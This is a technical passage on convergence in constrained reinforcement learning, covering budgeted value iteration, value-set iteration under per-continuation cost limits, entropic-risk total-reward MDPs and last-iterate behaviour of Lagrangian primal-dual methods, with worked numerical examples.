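Unlike Boutilier and Lu's operator, this one assigns the same β′ to every next state, which can change the answer. Suppose the next state is X or Y with equal probability, and spending 1 earns 10 in X but only 1 in Y. There is no discounting and the budget is 0.5. Boutilier and Lu's policy assigns 1 to X and nothing to Y, and earns 5. A policy that must assign the same amount to both spends 0.5 in each and earns 2.75.

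Carrara and colleagues' proof that the optimal values are a fixed point of their operator assumes that the policy respects β′ separately in each next state. A limit on expected cost from the start does not require this, so in the example with X and Y, the fixed point is worse than the best policy within the limit. The engine example is unaffected because an extra unit of budget is worth 0.609 in both states.

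### How a small cost error becomes a large reward error

If the policy is fixed, the operator only averages pairs of reward and cost values, with weights that don't depend on Q. Errors in both values then shrink by a factor of γ at each step, so the iteration converges to the policy's true reward and cost.

The optimality operator chooses the weights itself, and the permissible ones depend on Q_c. This fails the fixed-set test, and Carrara and colleagues give a counterexample to show that the contraction really is lost. Take any small ε > 0 and two value functions that are the same in every state:

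| | Action a₀ | Any other action |
|---|---|---|
| Q¹ | reward 0, cost 0 | reward 1/γ, cost ε |
| Q² | reward 0, cost ε | reward 1/γ, cost 2ε |

The rewards are identical and every cost differs by ε, so the sup-norm distance between Q¹ and Q² is ε. Suppose the budget for the next step is ε. Under Q¹, the rewarding action costs exactly ε, so the policy takes it and gets the pair (1/γ, ε). Under Q², a₀ already uses the whole budget, and giving any other action positive probability would exceed it, so the policy takes a₀ and gets (0, ε).

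The operator multiplies both pairs by γ and adds the same immediate reward and cost to each, so the outputs differ by γ × 1/γ = 1. The distance has grown from ε to at least 1, a factor of at least 1/ε. This factor is at least 100 when ε = 0.01, and it grows without bound as ε approaches 0.

Randomising removes the sudden jump but does not bound the expansion factor. If the costs in Q² were higher by only δ < ε, the policy could still take the rewarding action with probability 1 − δ/ε, and the outputs would differ by δ/ε, so the expansion factor is still 1/ε. Weighting cost errors w times as heavily as reward errors reduces the factor to 1/(wε), which is still unbounded as ε shrinks.

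One remedy would be to check c(s, a) + γβ′ ≤ β when choosing an action. This condition does not involve Q, so the operator is a contraction again if every state has a zero-cost action. The drawback is that all of β′ counts as spent, even when it is not needed from the next state onward.

The counterexample works for every process with at least two actions, because Q¹ and Q² do not depend on the process. For the same reason, it does not show that value iteration from a sensible start would ever produce such functions. Carrara and colleagues conclude that they can guarantee neither convergence nor a unique fixed point.

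### The smoothness conjecture

In the counterexample, a cost of ε buys a reward of 1/γ, so the slope of reward against cost is 1/(γε). Carrara and colleagues conjectured that the operator is a contraction if such slopes are small. Their condition is that for any two augmented actions in the same augmented state,

|difference in Q_r| ≤ L × |difference in Q_c|, with L < 1/γ − 1.

If no reward or cost changes by more than R, the upper edge of the hull should move by at most R vertically and R horizontally. The vertical move changes the reward at a given budget by at most R. The horizontal move changes it by at most LR, because the edge's slope is at most L. The total change is at most (1 + L)R, or γ(1 + L)R after discounting. The factor γ(1 + L) is below 1 exactly when L < 1/γ − 1.

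Taken literally, this bound allows one more unit of expected cost to change the expected reward by at most 0.111 units at γ = 0.9 and 0.0101 units at γ = 0.99. The slopes in the three-option example, 8 and 1, exceed both limits, as does the slope of 0.609 along the edge in the engine example.

But these thresholds depend on the unit of cost. If each engine replacement counted as 10 units instead of 1, and every budget were ten times as large, the slope would be 0.061, which satisfies the bound at γ = 0.9. The decisions would be the same, and value iteration would go through the same steps. A slope above 0.111 is therefore not evidence that the iteration will diverge. The argument works only if the slope stays below some finite limit throughout the iteration, but any finite limit is enough, because a change of units can then bring the slope below the bound.

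The proof sketch has two more serious problems. Banach's theorem requires the operator to turn functions that satisfy the condition into functions that also satisfy it. The sketch doesn't show that the operator does this, and in general it doesn't. The condition requires two actions with the same expected cost to have the same expected reward. But starting from a good engine, at an expected total cost of 2, keeping the engine earns 4.67 and replacing it earns 3.22. Even the optimal values for the engine therefore violate the condition, whatever units are used. A weaker condition, on the upper edge alone, would ignore the inferior action, but the operator would still have to preserve that condition.

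The second problem arises when the budget is more than large enough. The sketch contains the remark that this case "should be considered as well" but does not work it out, and the contraction fails there. Let γ = 0.9 and let the next budget be 1. Action a has reward 0 and cost 0. Action b has cost 1, with reward 0.01 under one value function and −0.01 under the other. The slopes are 0.01, well within the bound, and the functions differ by 0.02. Under the first function, the policy chooses b, at a cost of 1, and under the second it chooses a, at no cost. After discounting, the outputs differ by 0.9 in cost, 45 times the original distance.

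The operator is therefore not a contraction on the class that Carrara and colleagues describe. Steep slopes magnify cost errors into reward errors. When slopes are flat, a tiny change in reward can switch the policy to an action with a very different cost. When the budget is fully used under both value functions, the reward bound of γ(1 + L) still holds and the costs agree.

Carrara and colleagues called the claim a conjecture in their draft of May 2019, but stated it as a theorem, for the same class of functions, in the version published at NeurIPS 2019, a machine-learning conference. In the reviews published with the paper, one reviewer could not see why it was "a mere conjecture" and later raised the score because of "the new theorem". In the published paper, Carrara and colleagues add that the iteration "could diverge" if the optimal values are too steep, and suggest penalising large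 network weights to keep the values smooth. On their poster, they guarantee convergence only under "some (strong) assumptions". No later work appears to have proved a corrected version of the theorem or found a process in which the iteration diverges.

### Budgeted Fitted-Q in experiments

Carrara and colleagues turned the operator into a learning algorithm called Budgeted Fitted-Q. It starts from a batch of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward, a cost and the next state. In every sweep, it applies the operator to these records, using the recorded next state instead of an average over all possible ones. It then trains a neural network to predict the resulting pairs of reward and cost values. The network takes the state and the next budget as inputs and outputs one pair for each action.

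They tested it on three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent moves through a maze with a risky corridor that offers high rewards and a safe one with low rewards and no cost. In the second, a dialogue system has to fill in three items on a form, such as the area and price range of a restaurant. It can ask the user to speak, which often leads to recognition errors, or to type on a keypad, which avoids errors but may make the user hang up. The system incurs a cost if the user hangs up. In the third, a car on a two-lane road earns reward for speed and can overtake slow traffic by using the opposite lane. The cost is the share of time it spends in that lane.

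| Task | Discount factor | Episode length | Sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | 1 | 9 steps | 12 |
| Dialogue | 1 | 10 turns | 11 |
| Driving | 0.9 | 15 seconds | 15 |

Carrara and colleagues report that the iteration converged to a fixed point in their experiments. The smoothness condition cannot explain this in the first two tasks, because they use γ = 1, which makes the bound 1/γ − 1 equal to 0. Short episodes are a simpler explanation. In the dialogue task, the state includes the turn number, so each value depends only on values for later turns. Exact value iteration would therefore finish after about ten sweeps, just as it does with a budget that every action reduces. The experiments provide little evidence about tasks that run for hundreds of steps, where errors have much longer to grow.

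The corridor task mainly tested ways of collecting data. An agent that explored in the usual way, with random moves and a growing preference for high reward, spent most of its time in the risky corridor, and policies trained on its data did badly when the budget was small. Carrara and colleagues instead drew a random budget at the start of each episode and made the agent explore within it. This produced data from both corridors, and the resulting policies did well across the whole range of budgets.

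In the other two tasks, they compared Budgeted Fitted-Q with ten policies, each trained separately on the reward minus a different multiple of the cost. The single budgeted model earned almost as much reward as these policies, gave better control over the expected cost, and varied less between training runs.

The dialogue policy kept its average cost within every budget. In a sample conversation with a budget of 0, the system never offered the keypad, asked repeatedly for the item it had recognized least well, and ran out of turns. With a budget of 0.5, which allows the user to hang up in half of all conversations, the system offered the keypad for uncertain items, and the user hung up at the third offer.

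In the driving task, the car spent about 10% of its time in the opposite lane when its budget was 0. The budget was feasible, since the car could have met it exactly by staying in its own lane. Discounting does not explain the violation, because any time in the opposite lane exceeds a budget of 0 at every discount factor. Carrara and colleagues attribute the violation to cost estimates that were too low, which they say could come from using single recorded transitions in place of averages or from the neural network's approximation error. Such errors are hard to detect because the operator compares the budget with the estimated cost. If the estimate is too low, the constraint appears to hold at every sweep even though the policy violates it.

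## Can value iteration converge when its operator is not a contraction?

Value iteration can converge without a contraction if its operator T is monotone, meaning that V ≤ W implies TV ≤ TW, and the iteration starts from a suitable value function. The ordinary Bellman operator is monotone because raising the value of future states never lowers the best available total. With some cost limits and risk measures, the operator is no longer a contraction but is still monotone. The budgeted operator of Carrara and colleagues is not a contraction, and it is not monotone either, because raising the estimated cost of an action can lower the reward it returns.

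### Iterating downwards from an upper bound

Suppose TU ≤ U for some starting function U. Applying T to both sides gives T²U ≤ TU, and so on, so the iterates never increase. If V is a fixed point below U, then V = TᵏV ≤ TᵏU for every k, so the iterates never fall below V. The iterates therefore converge, and if their limit is a fixed point, it is the largest one below U.

A theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1955 guarantees that a monotone operator on a complete lattice has a largest fixed point. A complete lattice is an ordered set where every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The theorem does not guarantee that iteration reaches this fixed point. For example, the map on [0, 2] with T(x) = (x + 1)/2 for x > 1 and T(x) = x/2 for x ≤ 1 is monotone. Its iterates from 2 are 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, …, which approach 1, but T(1) = 0.5 and the only fixed point is 0. A convergence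 proof therefore also needs some form of continuity.

Monotonicity alone does not guarantee the unique fixed point or the geometric convergence rate that Banach's theorem gives for contractions. The map x ↦ x² on the numbers from 0 to 1 is monotone but has two fixed points, 0 and 1. Iteration from 1 stays at 1, while iteration from 0.99 converges to 0. The map x ↦ x/(1 + x) on the same interval is also monotone and has only one fixed point, 0, but it converges slowly. Its iterates from 1 are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on, so reaching an error of 0.01 takes 99 steps and reaching 0.001 takes 999. After 99 steps, one more step changes the value by only about 0.0001, a hundredth of the remaining error.

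When value iteration starts above the largest fixed point, every iterate is an upper bound on that fixed point, so a user who stops early at least knows that any error is an overestimate.

### A cost limit on every continuation

Gan and Mandal use this approach for a constraint that limits expected future cost after every history to θ(s), where s is the current state. Under such a rule, a rover that got a bad sensor reading could not enter tunnel A just because the expected cost would have been low after a good reading.

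With an ordinary cost limit, some optimal policy is stationary, so its action probabilities depend only on the current state. Here, stationary policies can do much worse than policies that also depend on the history. In Gan and Mandal's example, the process starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, moves to s₃, and then ends. The only choice that matters is at s₃, where action b has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and action a has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. The cost limit is 0 at s₁, and 1 at s₂ and s₃.

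A stationary policy can never choose b at s₃, because choosing it with any positive probability would break the limit for runs that began in s₁, so the policy earns nothing. A policy that remembers the starting state can choose a after s₁ and b after s₂, and earn γ/2.

Finding the best stationary policy is also NP-hard. For any discount factor, it remains NP-hard even if some small fixed loss of reward and violation of the limits are allowed. The proof encodes the logic problem 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each with three options such as "x is true" or "y is false". The process picks a clause at random, the policy picks one of its options, and the process moves to a state for the variable in that option. The limits are set so that picking "x is true" earns the full reward only if the policy then takes one action at x, and picking "x is false"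 only if it takes the other. A stationary policy must act the same way at x whichever clause led there, so a good policy corresponds to a good assignment of truth values. A policy with memory doesn't have this restriction, because it can choose the action at x that suits the option it picked.

### Value-set iteration

In the example, the best continuation from s₃ has a cost of 1 after s₂ but must have a cost of 0 after s₁, so a single number for s₃ is not enough. Value-set iteration instead assigns each state the set of all pairs of expected reward and cost that a permitted policy can achieve from it. This set is the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) for s₃, the segment from (0, 0) to (γ, γ) for s₂, and the point (0, 0) for s₁.

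The operator, Φ, computes a new set for each state s from the current sets:

1. Choose action probabilities at s.
2. For each action and each state it may lead to, choose a pair from that state's current set.
3. Average these pairs, multiply by γ, and add the expected immediate reward and cost.
4. Keep the result if its cost is at most θ(s).

The new set contains every pair that some combination of choices produces.

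Because of the last step, a tiny change in the input can change the output a lot. If the only available pair has a cost exactly at the limit, the operator keeps it, but if the cost is slightly higher, the operator removes the pair and leaves an empty set. Φ is therefore not a contraction in general.

The starting sets also matter because the operator has unwanted fixed points besides the empty sets. One pairs each achievable cost with every real number as a reward. This is a fixed point because if the reward at the next step can be any real number, so can the reward at this one.

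Gan and Mandal prove that iteration from a suitable starting set converges to the achievable sets, V*. The proof has six steps:

1. V* is a fixed point of Φ. A pair is achievable exactly when its cost is within the limit and it splits into an immediate part and achievable continuations.
2. Φ is monotone, because larger sets only add choices.
3. Rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, so no discounted total can exceed 1/(1 − γ) in size. Let B be the square of all pairs within that bound. B contains V*, and Φ maps B into itself because 1 + γ/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ).
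4. Starting from B, the sets therefore never grow, and they always contain V*.
5. The pairs that are never removed form a fixed point. At every iteration, some choice of action probabilities and continuations produces each of these pairs. The choices are bounded, so a subsequence of them converges. The sets are closed, so the limiting continuations are also never removed.
6. Every pair in a bounded fixed point is achievable. A policy can take the pair as its target, split it into action probabilities and continuations, act, and adopt the continuation for the next state as its new target. The gap between the target and the true expected total is at most γ times the average gap one step later. After n steps, this bounds the original gap by γⁿ times a constant, so the gap must be zero.

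The surviving pairs therefore form exactly V*. The last step still relies on discounting, which makes evaluating a fixed policy a contraction even though Φ is not one. The same construction shows how to run the policy, which needs to store only its current target, however long the history becomes.

### A grid version that finishes

The exact iteration has no guaranteed rate, and describing its sets can require exponentially many inequalities. Gan and Mandal therefore use a grid with spacing

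ξ = (1 − γ) × min{ε, δ/2},

where ε is the acceptable loss of reward and δ the acceptable violation of each limit. After each application of Φ, the algorithm enlarges every set by ξ in all directions, finds the grid points inside, and takes their convex hull. This rounding never removes an achievable pair.

Each iteration either leaves all the sets unchanged, which ends the run, or removes at least one grid point. If there are |S| states and the starting square contains N grid points, the run therefore takes at most on the order of |S| × N iterations.

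The resulting policy's return is within ε of the best permitted policy's, and it exceeds each limit by at most δ. Its target may be off by ξ at every step, which adds up to at most ξ/(1 − γ) after discounting. This total is at most ε and at most δ/2, and the other δ/2 covers the enlargement of the sets. If the final set for the starting state is empty, no policy can satisfy the limits exactly, but a nonempty set guarantees only that some policy violates them by at most δ.

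For a fixed discount factor, the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/δ, but the worst case is still very large. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the spacing is 0.01 and the square contains about 4 million grid points for each state. At γ = 0.99 it contains about 40 billion, because the number of points grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ). In Gan and Mandal's one reported test, with 4 states and 5 actions, the iteration finished after 37 steps. Their code saves time by searching for the corners of each set instead of checking every grid point. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of costs, so handling more than one type of cost would be much harder.

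### Undiscounted reward under entropic risk

Many tasks, such as games, end on their own and give no reason to discount later rewards. If every policy eventually terminates and the objective is the expected total reward, value iteration still converges at a geometric rate, because several sweeps together form a contraction. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) credits this result to Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis, who also proved convergence in a more general case where the operator is not a contraction.

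Su, Petrik and Grand-Clément (2025), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, replace the expected total with its entropic risk. They prove that some stationary policy is optimal, whereas most risk-averse objectives with discounting require policies that remember the past. One of their methods is exponential value iteration. It works with W(s), the expected value of exp(−β × total reward) from state s. A smaller W is better, because the certainty equivalent is −(1/β) log W. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the update is

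(TW)(s) = minₐ E[exp(−βr) W(s′)],

with W = 1 once the process has ended. The weight exp(−βr) takes the place of the discount factor, and it is greater than 1 whenever the reward is negative. The proof of contraction then fails, but the weights are still positive, so T is monotone.

Suppose a process loses 1 at every step and then continues with probability 0.9. Its expected total is −10. The update is W ↦ e^β (0.1 + 0.9W), which multiplies any error in W by 0.9e^β. This factor is below 1 only if β < ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105. In that case,

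W = 0.1e^β / (1 − 0.9e^β).

| β | Certainty equivalent | Error factor per sweep | Sweeps to cut the error in W to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −13.38 | 0.946 | 84 |
| 0.1 | −30.29 | 0.995 | 860 |
| 0.105 | −54.58 | 0.9996 | 12,774 |
| 0.11 | −∞ | 1.005 | never |

A long run has a small probability, but its penalty grows exponentially with its length. When β is above the threshold, the penalty grows faster than the probability falls, so the certainty equivalent is minus infinity even though the process is certain to stop. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that guaranteed stopping makes the expected total finite, but a finite entropic value also requires a small enough β.

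Above the threshold, the iteration can appear to converge when it does not. At β = 0.11, starting from W = 1, the certainty equivalent falls by less with each sweep, but always by at least 0.042. With a stopping tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm would stop after about 390 sweeps and return a value of about −44. Solving the fixed-point equation gives W = −24, which is impossible because W is an average of exponentials and must be positive.

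### What replaces the contraction

*Affine Monotonic and Risk-Sensitive Models in Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2016) gives conditions under which exponential value iteration converges. For a fixed policy, the update has the form W ↦ b + AW, where A is a matrix of nonnegative weights and b covers transitions that end the process. Bertsekas calls a policy contractive if the powers of A shrink to zero. In the example above, A is the single number 0.9e^β.

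For problems with finitely many states and actions, Bertsekas assumes that at least one policy is contractive and that, for every policy that is not contractive, the sum b + Ab + A²b + … is infinite in some state. The optimal W is then the only nonnegative fixed point, and value iteration converges to it from every nonnegative start. The second assumption holds if every policy eventually stops. A policy that is not contractive has a group of states where the weights fail to shrink, and the sum keeps growing because the process can end from those states.

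The proof bounds the iterates between two sequences. Iterates that start from zero rise to a fixed point. Iterates that start above the optimal W stay at or below those of the optimal policy's update, which converge to the optimal W because that policy is contractive. Any other starting point lies between one below the optimum and one above it, so by monotonicity its iterates converge to the same limit.

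The operator can expand distances and still converge. Suppose that the process above also offers the choice of paying 20 to stop at once. At β = 0.05 it is better to continue, because −13.38 is better than −20. At β = 0.11 it is better to pay, and the update is

W ↦ min{9.03, 1.116 × (0.1 + 0.9W)}.

This operator maps 1 and 2 to 1.116 and 2.121, which are slightly further apart. Because there is only one state, weighting the norm cannot make the operator a contraction. Value iteration still reaches the correct value, 9.03, from every nonnegative start. It takes about 60 sweeps from 1 and one sweep from any start above 9.03.

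### Policies that never stop

If some policies never stop, the limit of value iteration can depend on the starting point. Suppose the only choices are to wait at no cost or stop at cost 1. The update is W ↦ min{W, e^β}, and every number from 0 to e^β is a fixed point. Starting at e^β or above gives the value of stopping. Starting at 1 gives the value of waiting forever, which is optimal because it has no cost. Starting at 0 gives an infinitely good value that no policy can achieve.

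Bertsekas proves that value iteration converges to the largest fixed point if it starts high enough, and that this fixed point is the best value among contractive policies. If one of those policies achieves that value, convergence is also geometric in a weighted sup norm, because iterates from above are at most as far from the limit as they would be under that policy's update, which is a contraction. A user who needs the process to finish may prefer this solution even when waiting forever would give a better value.

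The true optimum may not be a fixed point. In one of Bertsekas's examples, the first state leads with equal probability to one of two endless cycles. The running total of costs repeats the values 1, −1 and 0 in the first cycle, and −1, 1 and 0 in the second. Bertsekas takes β = 1 and measures each policy by the highest level to which its expected exponential cost keeps returning. For each cycle, this level is e, about 2.72. From the first state, however, the expectation averages over both cycles, and one is at its high point when the other is at its low point, so it never exceeds (e + 1/e)/2, about 1.54. The Bellman equation would require the first state's value to be the average of the two cycle values, which is e, so the optimal values do not satisfy it.

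### Learning the values from experience

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the values must be estimated from samples. Su and colleagues adapt Q-learning, which updates an estimate Q(s, a) after each observed step. Let z be the reward plus the best estimate at the next state, minus the old estimate. Ordinary Q-learning changes the estimate by a small multiple of z, and the entropic version changes it by the same multiple of 1 − exp(−βz). At β = 0.1, this expression is 0.63 for z = 10 and −1.72 for z = −10, so a worse-than-expected result changes the estimate more than a better-than-expected result of the same size.

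Su and colleagues prove that this method converges to the optimal values. Since the operator may not be a contraction, they rely on its other properties and require z to stay within a preset range. If z leaves the range, the algorithm returns minus infinity. The user must therefore choose a range wide enough to allow ordinary variation in z but narrow enough to detect a diverging value.

Another option is entropic value at risk (EVaR), which removes the need to pick a safe β. At level α, EVaR is the maximum over all β > 0 of the entropic certainty equivalent plus (log α)/β. Values of β that give minus infinity don't affect this maximum, so EVaR stays finite if every policy eventually stops. The algorithm learns values for several β at once and uses the best. For the process that loses 1 per step, EVaR at α = 0.1 is about −46.9, with the maximum near β = 0.084. The CVaR of this process at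 the same level is −31.85, so EVaR can be considerably more cautious than CVaR, although Su and colleagues describe it as a close approximation.

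## What do Lagrangian methods converge to?

A Lagrangian method replaces a cost limit with a penalty on cost, weighted by the Lagrange multiplier λ, and searches for the correct λ. For any fixed λ, value iteration converges as usual. The search for λ also succeeds under mild conditions, but at the correct λ several policies are often equally good on the penalized objective, and most of them exceed the cost limit or stay below it. The basic method can therefore find the correct multiplier while its policy keeps switching.

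### A fixed price on cost

Let R(π) and C(π) be the expected total discounted reward and cost of a policy π, and let d be the limit on cost. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so maximising L means maximising the expected total of r − λc. This is an ordinary decision process with a different reward. Its Bellman operator,

(T_λ V)(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] },

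contracts by γ for every λ, because the price cancels in the proof just as the reward does.

In the engine example, each replacement costs 1 and the limit is 2. At λ = 0.60, value iteration gives the policy of always replacing a worn engine, with an expected cost of 3.10, and at λ = 0.62 it gives the policy of never replacing one, with a cost of 0. The two policies tie at λ = 0.609.

### The dual problem

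Let D(λ) be the maximum of L(π, λ) over all policies. A policy that meets the limit has C(π) ≤ d, so its Lagrangian is at least R(π). D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best reward within the limit, for every λ ≥ 0. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes this bound as low as possible. For the engine:

| λ | Best policy for a worn engine | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Replace | 5.34 |
| 0.5 | Replace | 4.79 |
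| 0.609 | Tie | 4.67 |
| 0.8 | Keep | 5.05 |

The lowest bound, 4.67, equals the best reward within the limit, so there is no duality gap. This is because the constrained problem can be written as a linear program, and linear programs have no duality gap. Reward and cost are linear in the frequencies ρ(s, a), though not in the action probabilities. The optimal λ is how much the best reward would rise if the limit allowed one more unit of cost. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap is also zero for a general class of policies, but notes that this does not mean the problem can always be solved.

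Most convergence proofs also assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy π̄ to stay below the limit by a margin ξ > 0. This keeps the optimal multiplier λ* bounded. The Lagrangian of π̄ at λ* is at least R(π̄) + λ*ξ, and it cannot exceed D(λ*), which is the optimal reward R(π*). This gives the bound that Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, use to confine the search to an interval:

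λ* ≤ (R(π*) − R(π̄)) / ξ.

In the engine example, never replacing leaves a margin of 2, so the bound is (4.67 − 3.45)/2 = 0.61, which happens to be exact. If the limit were 0, no policy would have any margin, and every λ of at least 0.609 would be optimal.

The duality gap can reappear if the model is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, where a transition probability is known only to lie in a range and the policy is evaluated in the worst case. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

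### Why the right price does not identify the policy

Consider a process with one state and two actions. Action a has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action b has neither, and the limit is 0.5 per step. If the policy picks a with probability p, its Lagrangian per step is

p − λ(p − 0.5) = (1 − λ)p + 0.5λ.

The best policy within the limit has p = ½ and earns 0.5 per step. If λ is below 1, the greedy policy always picks a, at twice the permitted cost. If λ is above 1, it always picks b and earns nothing. At λ = 1, which solves the dual problem, every policy has a Lagrangian of 0.5. Value iteration converges to the correct value at λ = 1, but that value does not determine p.

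Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (*ReLOAD*, 2023) and Ding and colleagues both use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that solving the ordinary problem at λ* also solves the constrained one. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem is widespread. An optimal constrained policy always maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but so does some policy that never randomises, because maximising the Lagrangian at a fixed λ is an ordinary decision problem. If the constrained problem requires randomising, at least two policies must therefore tie at λ*.

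In one example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible at a base between them. The optimal policy picks each of the two available moves with probability ½. When both multipliers equal 1, every policy has the same Lagrangian value. If either multiplier exceeds 1, the agent always stays in the region with the larger one. If both are below 1, it spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time to meet both regions' requirements.

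### What the multiplier updates do

The usual way to solve the dual problem is to raise λ when the current policy costs too much and lower it when the policy costs too little:

λₖ₊₁ = max{0, λₖ + η(costₖ − d)}.

In the one-state example with η = 0.6, the multiplier λ starts at 0, rises by 0.3 each round to 1.2, and then alternates between 0.9 and 1.2 forever. The policy picks a for the first four rounds and then alternates between b and a. A smaller step does not stop the alternation. With η = 0.06, λ ends up alternating between 0.99 and 1.02, close to its optimal value, but the policy's cost still alternates between 1 and 0.

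The average of the policies does much better. The method chooses action a in 52 of the first 100 rounds and 502 of the first 1,000, so the average cost is 0.52 after 100 rounds and 0.502 after 1,000. The multiplier accumulates the violations, so the total excess cost after K rounds is at most λ_K/η. Here λ_K/η never exceeds 2, so the average excess is at most 2/K.

A proof of average-iterate convergence therefore gives little information about the last iterate, the policy the algorithm has when it stops. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the policy alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground.

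### Using the average

One remedy is to store every policy, draw one at random before each run, and follow it throughout. In the engine example, this means always replacing worn engines in 64% of runs and never in the rest, which gives the required overall expected cost of 2.

Averaging the action probabilities instead would give a different result. Replacing a worn engine with probability 0.64 at every step, rather than the correct 0.41, has an expected cost of 2.57, which is well over the limit.

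Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that storing every policy takes a lot of memory. They also note that the constraint holds only on average over the random draw of a policy, so a single stored policy may violate it badly.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid storing policies by treating λ as part of the state. They train one policy that can act at any λ and continue updating λ while the policy is in use. As the agent falls behind on a requirement, the multiplier rises until the agent changes its behavior. With probability 1, the long-run average meets every limit, and the average reward is within ηB²/2 of optimal, where B is the largest possible violation in one step. In a test with four regions to visit, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

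This works well when the process runs indefinitely and only the long-run average matters. It doesn't produce a fixed policy, and the agent can violate a limit for a while before the multiplier responds. The delay is longer if the policy has to be relearned after each change in λ. In one such experiment, the multiplier crossed the switching point after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy changed only after about 390,000.

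### Breaking the tie with regularisation

Another remedy is to change the objective slightly so that only one policy is optimal at each λ. The usual choice is an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for being less predictable. In the one-state example, the objective becomes

(1 − λ)p + 0.5λ + τH(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

and τ > 0 sets the size of the bonus. The best policy is then p = 1/(1 + exp(−(1 − λ)/τ)). This falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as λ rises, and equals ½ at λ = 1. With τ = 0.1 and the same step size of 0.6 as before, the updates settle:

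| Round | λ, no bonus | p, no bonus | λ, with bonus | p, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

With a limit of 0.3, the multiplier would settle at 1.085 and the policy at p = 0.3, so the bonus does not simply push the policy towards p = ½.

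With several states, the bonus does distort the policy. For example, the engine's owner would sometimes replace a good engine. The resulting loss of reward is at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ), where |A| is the number of actions. A smaller τ reduces this loss but makes the policy react more sharply to λ, so the multiplier's step size must be smaller. In the one-state example, the updates converge only if the step size is below 8τ.

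Many methods also add a term μλ²/2 to the dual problem. With small enough steps, the multiplier update is then a contraction, so errors from earlier rounds shrink geometrically. But the solution exceeds the cost limit by μλ. In the one-state example with μ = 0.01, the policy's cost settles at about 0.51.

Ding and colleagues regularise the policy and the multiplier and update them together. After on the order of ε⁻⁶ steps, up to logarithmic factors, the last policy's reward is within ε of optimal, and the policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. They also show that aiming for a slightly stricter limit can remove the violation. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves last-iterate convergence for a similar scheme with any number of limits.

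### Optimistic updates

The one-state example has so far used dual descent, which solves the penalised problem completely after every change in λ. A primal-dual method takes only one step towards a better policy before changing λ. Each round therefore takes less computation, but the policy can still fail to converge.

If x = p − ½ and y = λ − 1, the Lagrangian of the one-state example is 0.5 − xy. The policy tries to raise it and the multiplier tries to lower it, with the solution at x = y = 0. Gradient steps of size η give

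x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx.

Each step is at right angles to the direction of the solution, so it increases the distance from the solution by a factor of √(1 + η²). If the method starts at p = 0.6 and λ = 1 with η = 0.1, the distance grows from 0.1 to 0.16 in 100 steps. The path spirals outwards until p reaches 0 or 1.

An optimistic update uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which amounts to guessing that the gradient will change by the same amount again. This bends the path inwards. From the same start, 100 optimistic steps reduce the distance to 0.06.

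Moskovitz and colleagues prove that optimistic updates converge in the last iterate when applied to both the frequencies ρ(s, a) and the multipliers. The proof relies on the Lagrangian being linear in each. It gives a geometric rate only under strong monotonicity, an extra condition that a linear Lagrangian does not satisfy on its own. They also show that updating only one of the two optimistically is not enough in general. In the one-state example, the iterates circle the solution at an almost constant distance when the multiplier updates are optimistic and the policy updates are ordinary.

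Ding and colleagues apply optimism directly to the action probabilities and prove that the distance to the set of solutions shrinks geometrically. Their result requires that all optimal policies visit any given state with the same frequency, and that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. The engine example fails the second requirement because the engine always starts in good condition. The rate also depends on a problem-specific constant, and Lu and colleagues object that such constants may be unbounded.

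### From dual descent to primal-dual

Lu and colleagues prove last-iterate guarantees for a family of methods that range from dual descent to primal-dual. Each round has two parts:

1. Starting from the previous policy, take K steps towards the best policy for the current λ, including an entropy bonus.
2. Measure the policy's cost and update λ, with or without the extra term μλ²/2.

After the last round, the algorithm fixes λ and takes a few more policy steps. This is safe because the entropy bonus makes only one policy optimal at each λ. If the extra term is absent, the algorithm fixes λ at the average of all the multipliers instead, which is much easier to store than an average of policies.

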